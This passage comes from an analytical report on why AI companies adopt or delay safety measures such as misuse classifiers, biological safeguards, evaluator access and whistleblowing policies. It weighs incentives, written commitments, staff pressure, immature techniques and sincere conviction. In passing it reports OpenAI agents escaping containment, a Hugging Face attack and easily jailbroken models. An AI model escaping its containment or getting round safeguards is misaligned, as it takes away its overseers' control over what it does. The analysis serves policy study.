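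**Falling computing costs** make it easier for Anthropic to keep classifiers running, but they cannot explain why it started using them. Anthropic put the older kind on Claude Opus 4 eight months before it announced much cheaper ones. Wrongful refusals had fallen before the Opus 4 deployment, and without that drop the classifiers would probably have lost Anthropic many customers.

**Earlier commitments** are the main cause in three cases. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied biological safeguards that their own written rules called for, and Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators before it gave METR access. A written rule helps because a company adopts it before knowing exactly when it will have to pay for the safeguard. The rule also gives employees who want the safeguard something to cite when they argue for it internally.

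But companies seem to keep commitments only until they become too burdensome. Anthropic relaxed its security standard for insiders and dropped its pause pledge, and OpenAI gave its assessors less access than Altman had promised.

The public record contains little evidence that staff pressure works by itself. Leike's public resignation apparently did not get safety researchers the computing power that OpenAI had promised. Staff have had more success when they told outsiders about a problem, as they did about OpenAI's agreements not to criticise the company. But successful pressure inside a company usually leaves no public trace, so staff pressure is probably more important than it appears in the table.

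### What the rival explanations predict

Besides incentives, **immature techniques** could also explain the delays. If they were the main cause, companies facing the same technical obstacle would be late by similar amounts, and the delay would end soon after somebody found a solution. This explanation fits plans for controlling AI systems smarter than people, which are inadequate everywhere. It also fits parts of the strongest security for model weights, such as chips with features that manufacturers do not yet offer.

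Unfinished research does not explain the slow adoption of misuse classifiers. Anthropic had published the method by early 2025, but Google's and xAI's models were still easy to jailbreak in 2026. It explains delays in whistleblowing policies even less, since writing one requires no research.

California and OpenAI disagree about how far immature safety methods explain the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls it an industry-wide problem. Both could be partly right, because nobody has yet solved permanent containment, but some of the missing safeguards, such as separate logins, were simple.

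Another possible explanation is that many measures are not needed yet. If so, developers would add a safeguard when their models became dangerous enough, whether or not anyone was watching, and would not move the threshold as their models approached it. The biological safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI fit the first prediction very well, because both companies added them at launch, before any known attack. xAI's late filters for Grok 4 do not fit it, and neither does OpenAI's decision to keep testing after its agents first escaped.

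The second prediction fits the record less well. Anthropic changed both its security standard and its pause pledge when they were about to matter. It may have had good reasons each time, but if a safeguard just isn't needed yet, a company doesn't need to weaken the rule that will eventually require it. This view also doesn't justify delaying work that takes a long time, such as constructing shielded buildings.

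**Sincere conviction** is the hardest explanation to test. The formula leaves it out, and adding a term s for how much a company's leaders care about safety would not help much, because a large enough s would explain any measure the company adopted and a small enough s any measure it neglected. The explanation is useful only if it makes predictions that the formula does not. Sincere companies should adopt some measures that nobody can see and that bring no profit, stick to their position when officials push the other way, and behave differently from less sincere companies that face the same incentives.

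There is some evidence for each. OpenAI kept its models' reasoning out of their rewards when outsiders could not check, although this also helped its engineers. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. The refusal was costly and went against official pressure, but it was also very public and may have won Anthropic some customers and recruits. xAI competes in the same market as Anthropic but has adopted far fewer costly safeguards, and differences in size and age probably don't fully explain the gap.

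The evidence against is also substantial. The Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses and began to seek defence work. Anthropic left its biological filters off 133 million chats with contractors, where no outsider would have noticed. That may have been an oversight, but a company that cared equally about visible and invisible safeguards should make such mistakes about equally often with both.

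Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for some conviction. They assume that teachers will do some unmeasured work without a bonus, because people often take satisfaction in a job up to a certain level of effort and need a reward only to go beyond it. Developers in 2026 behaved much like this. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up weeks of training and withheld finished models when they judged the danger serious, but neither would promise to stop for the years that protection against states might take.

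The auditors that companies promised to hire under the Accord could help show whether companies adopt safeguards out of conviction or because of incentives. Internal safeguards that a company built long ago and never mentioned would be good evidence of conviction, while incentives would be the better explanation if most of the safeguards date from the weeks before the auditors arrived.
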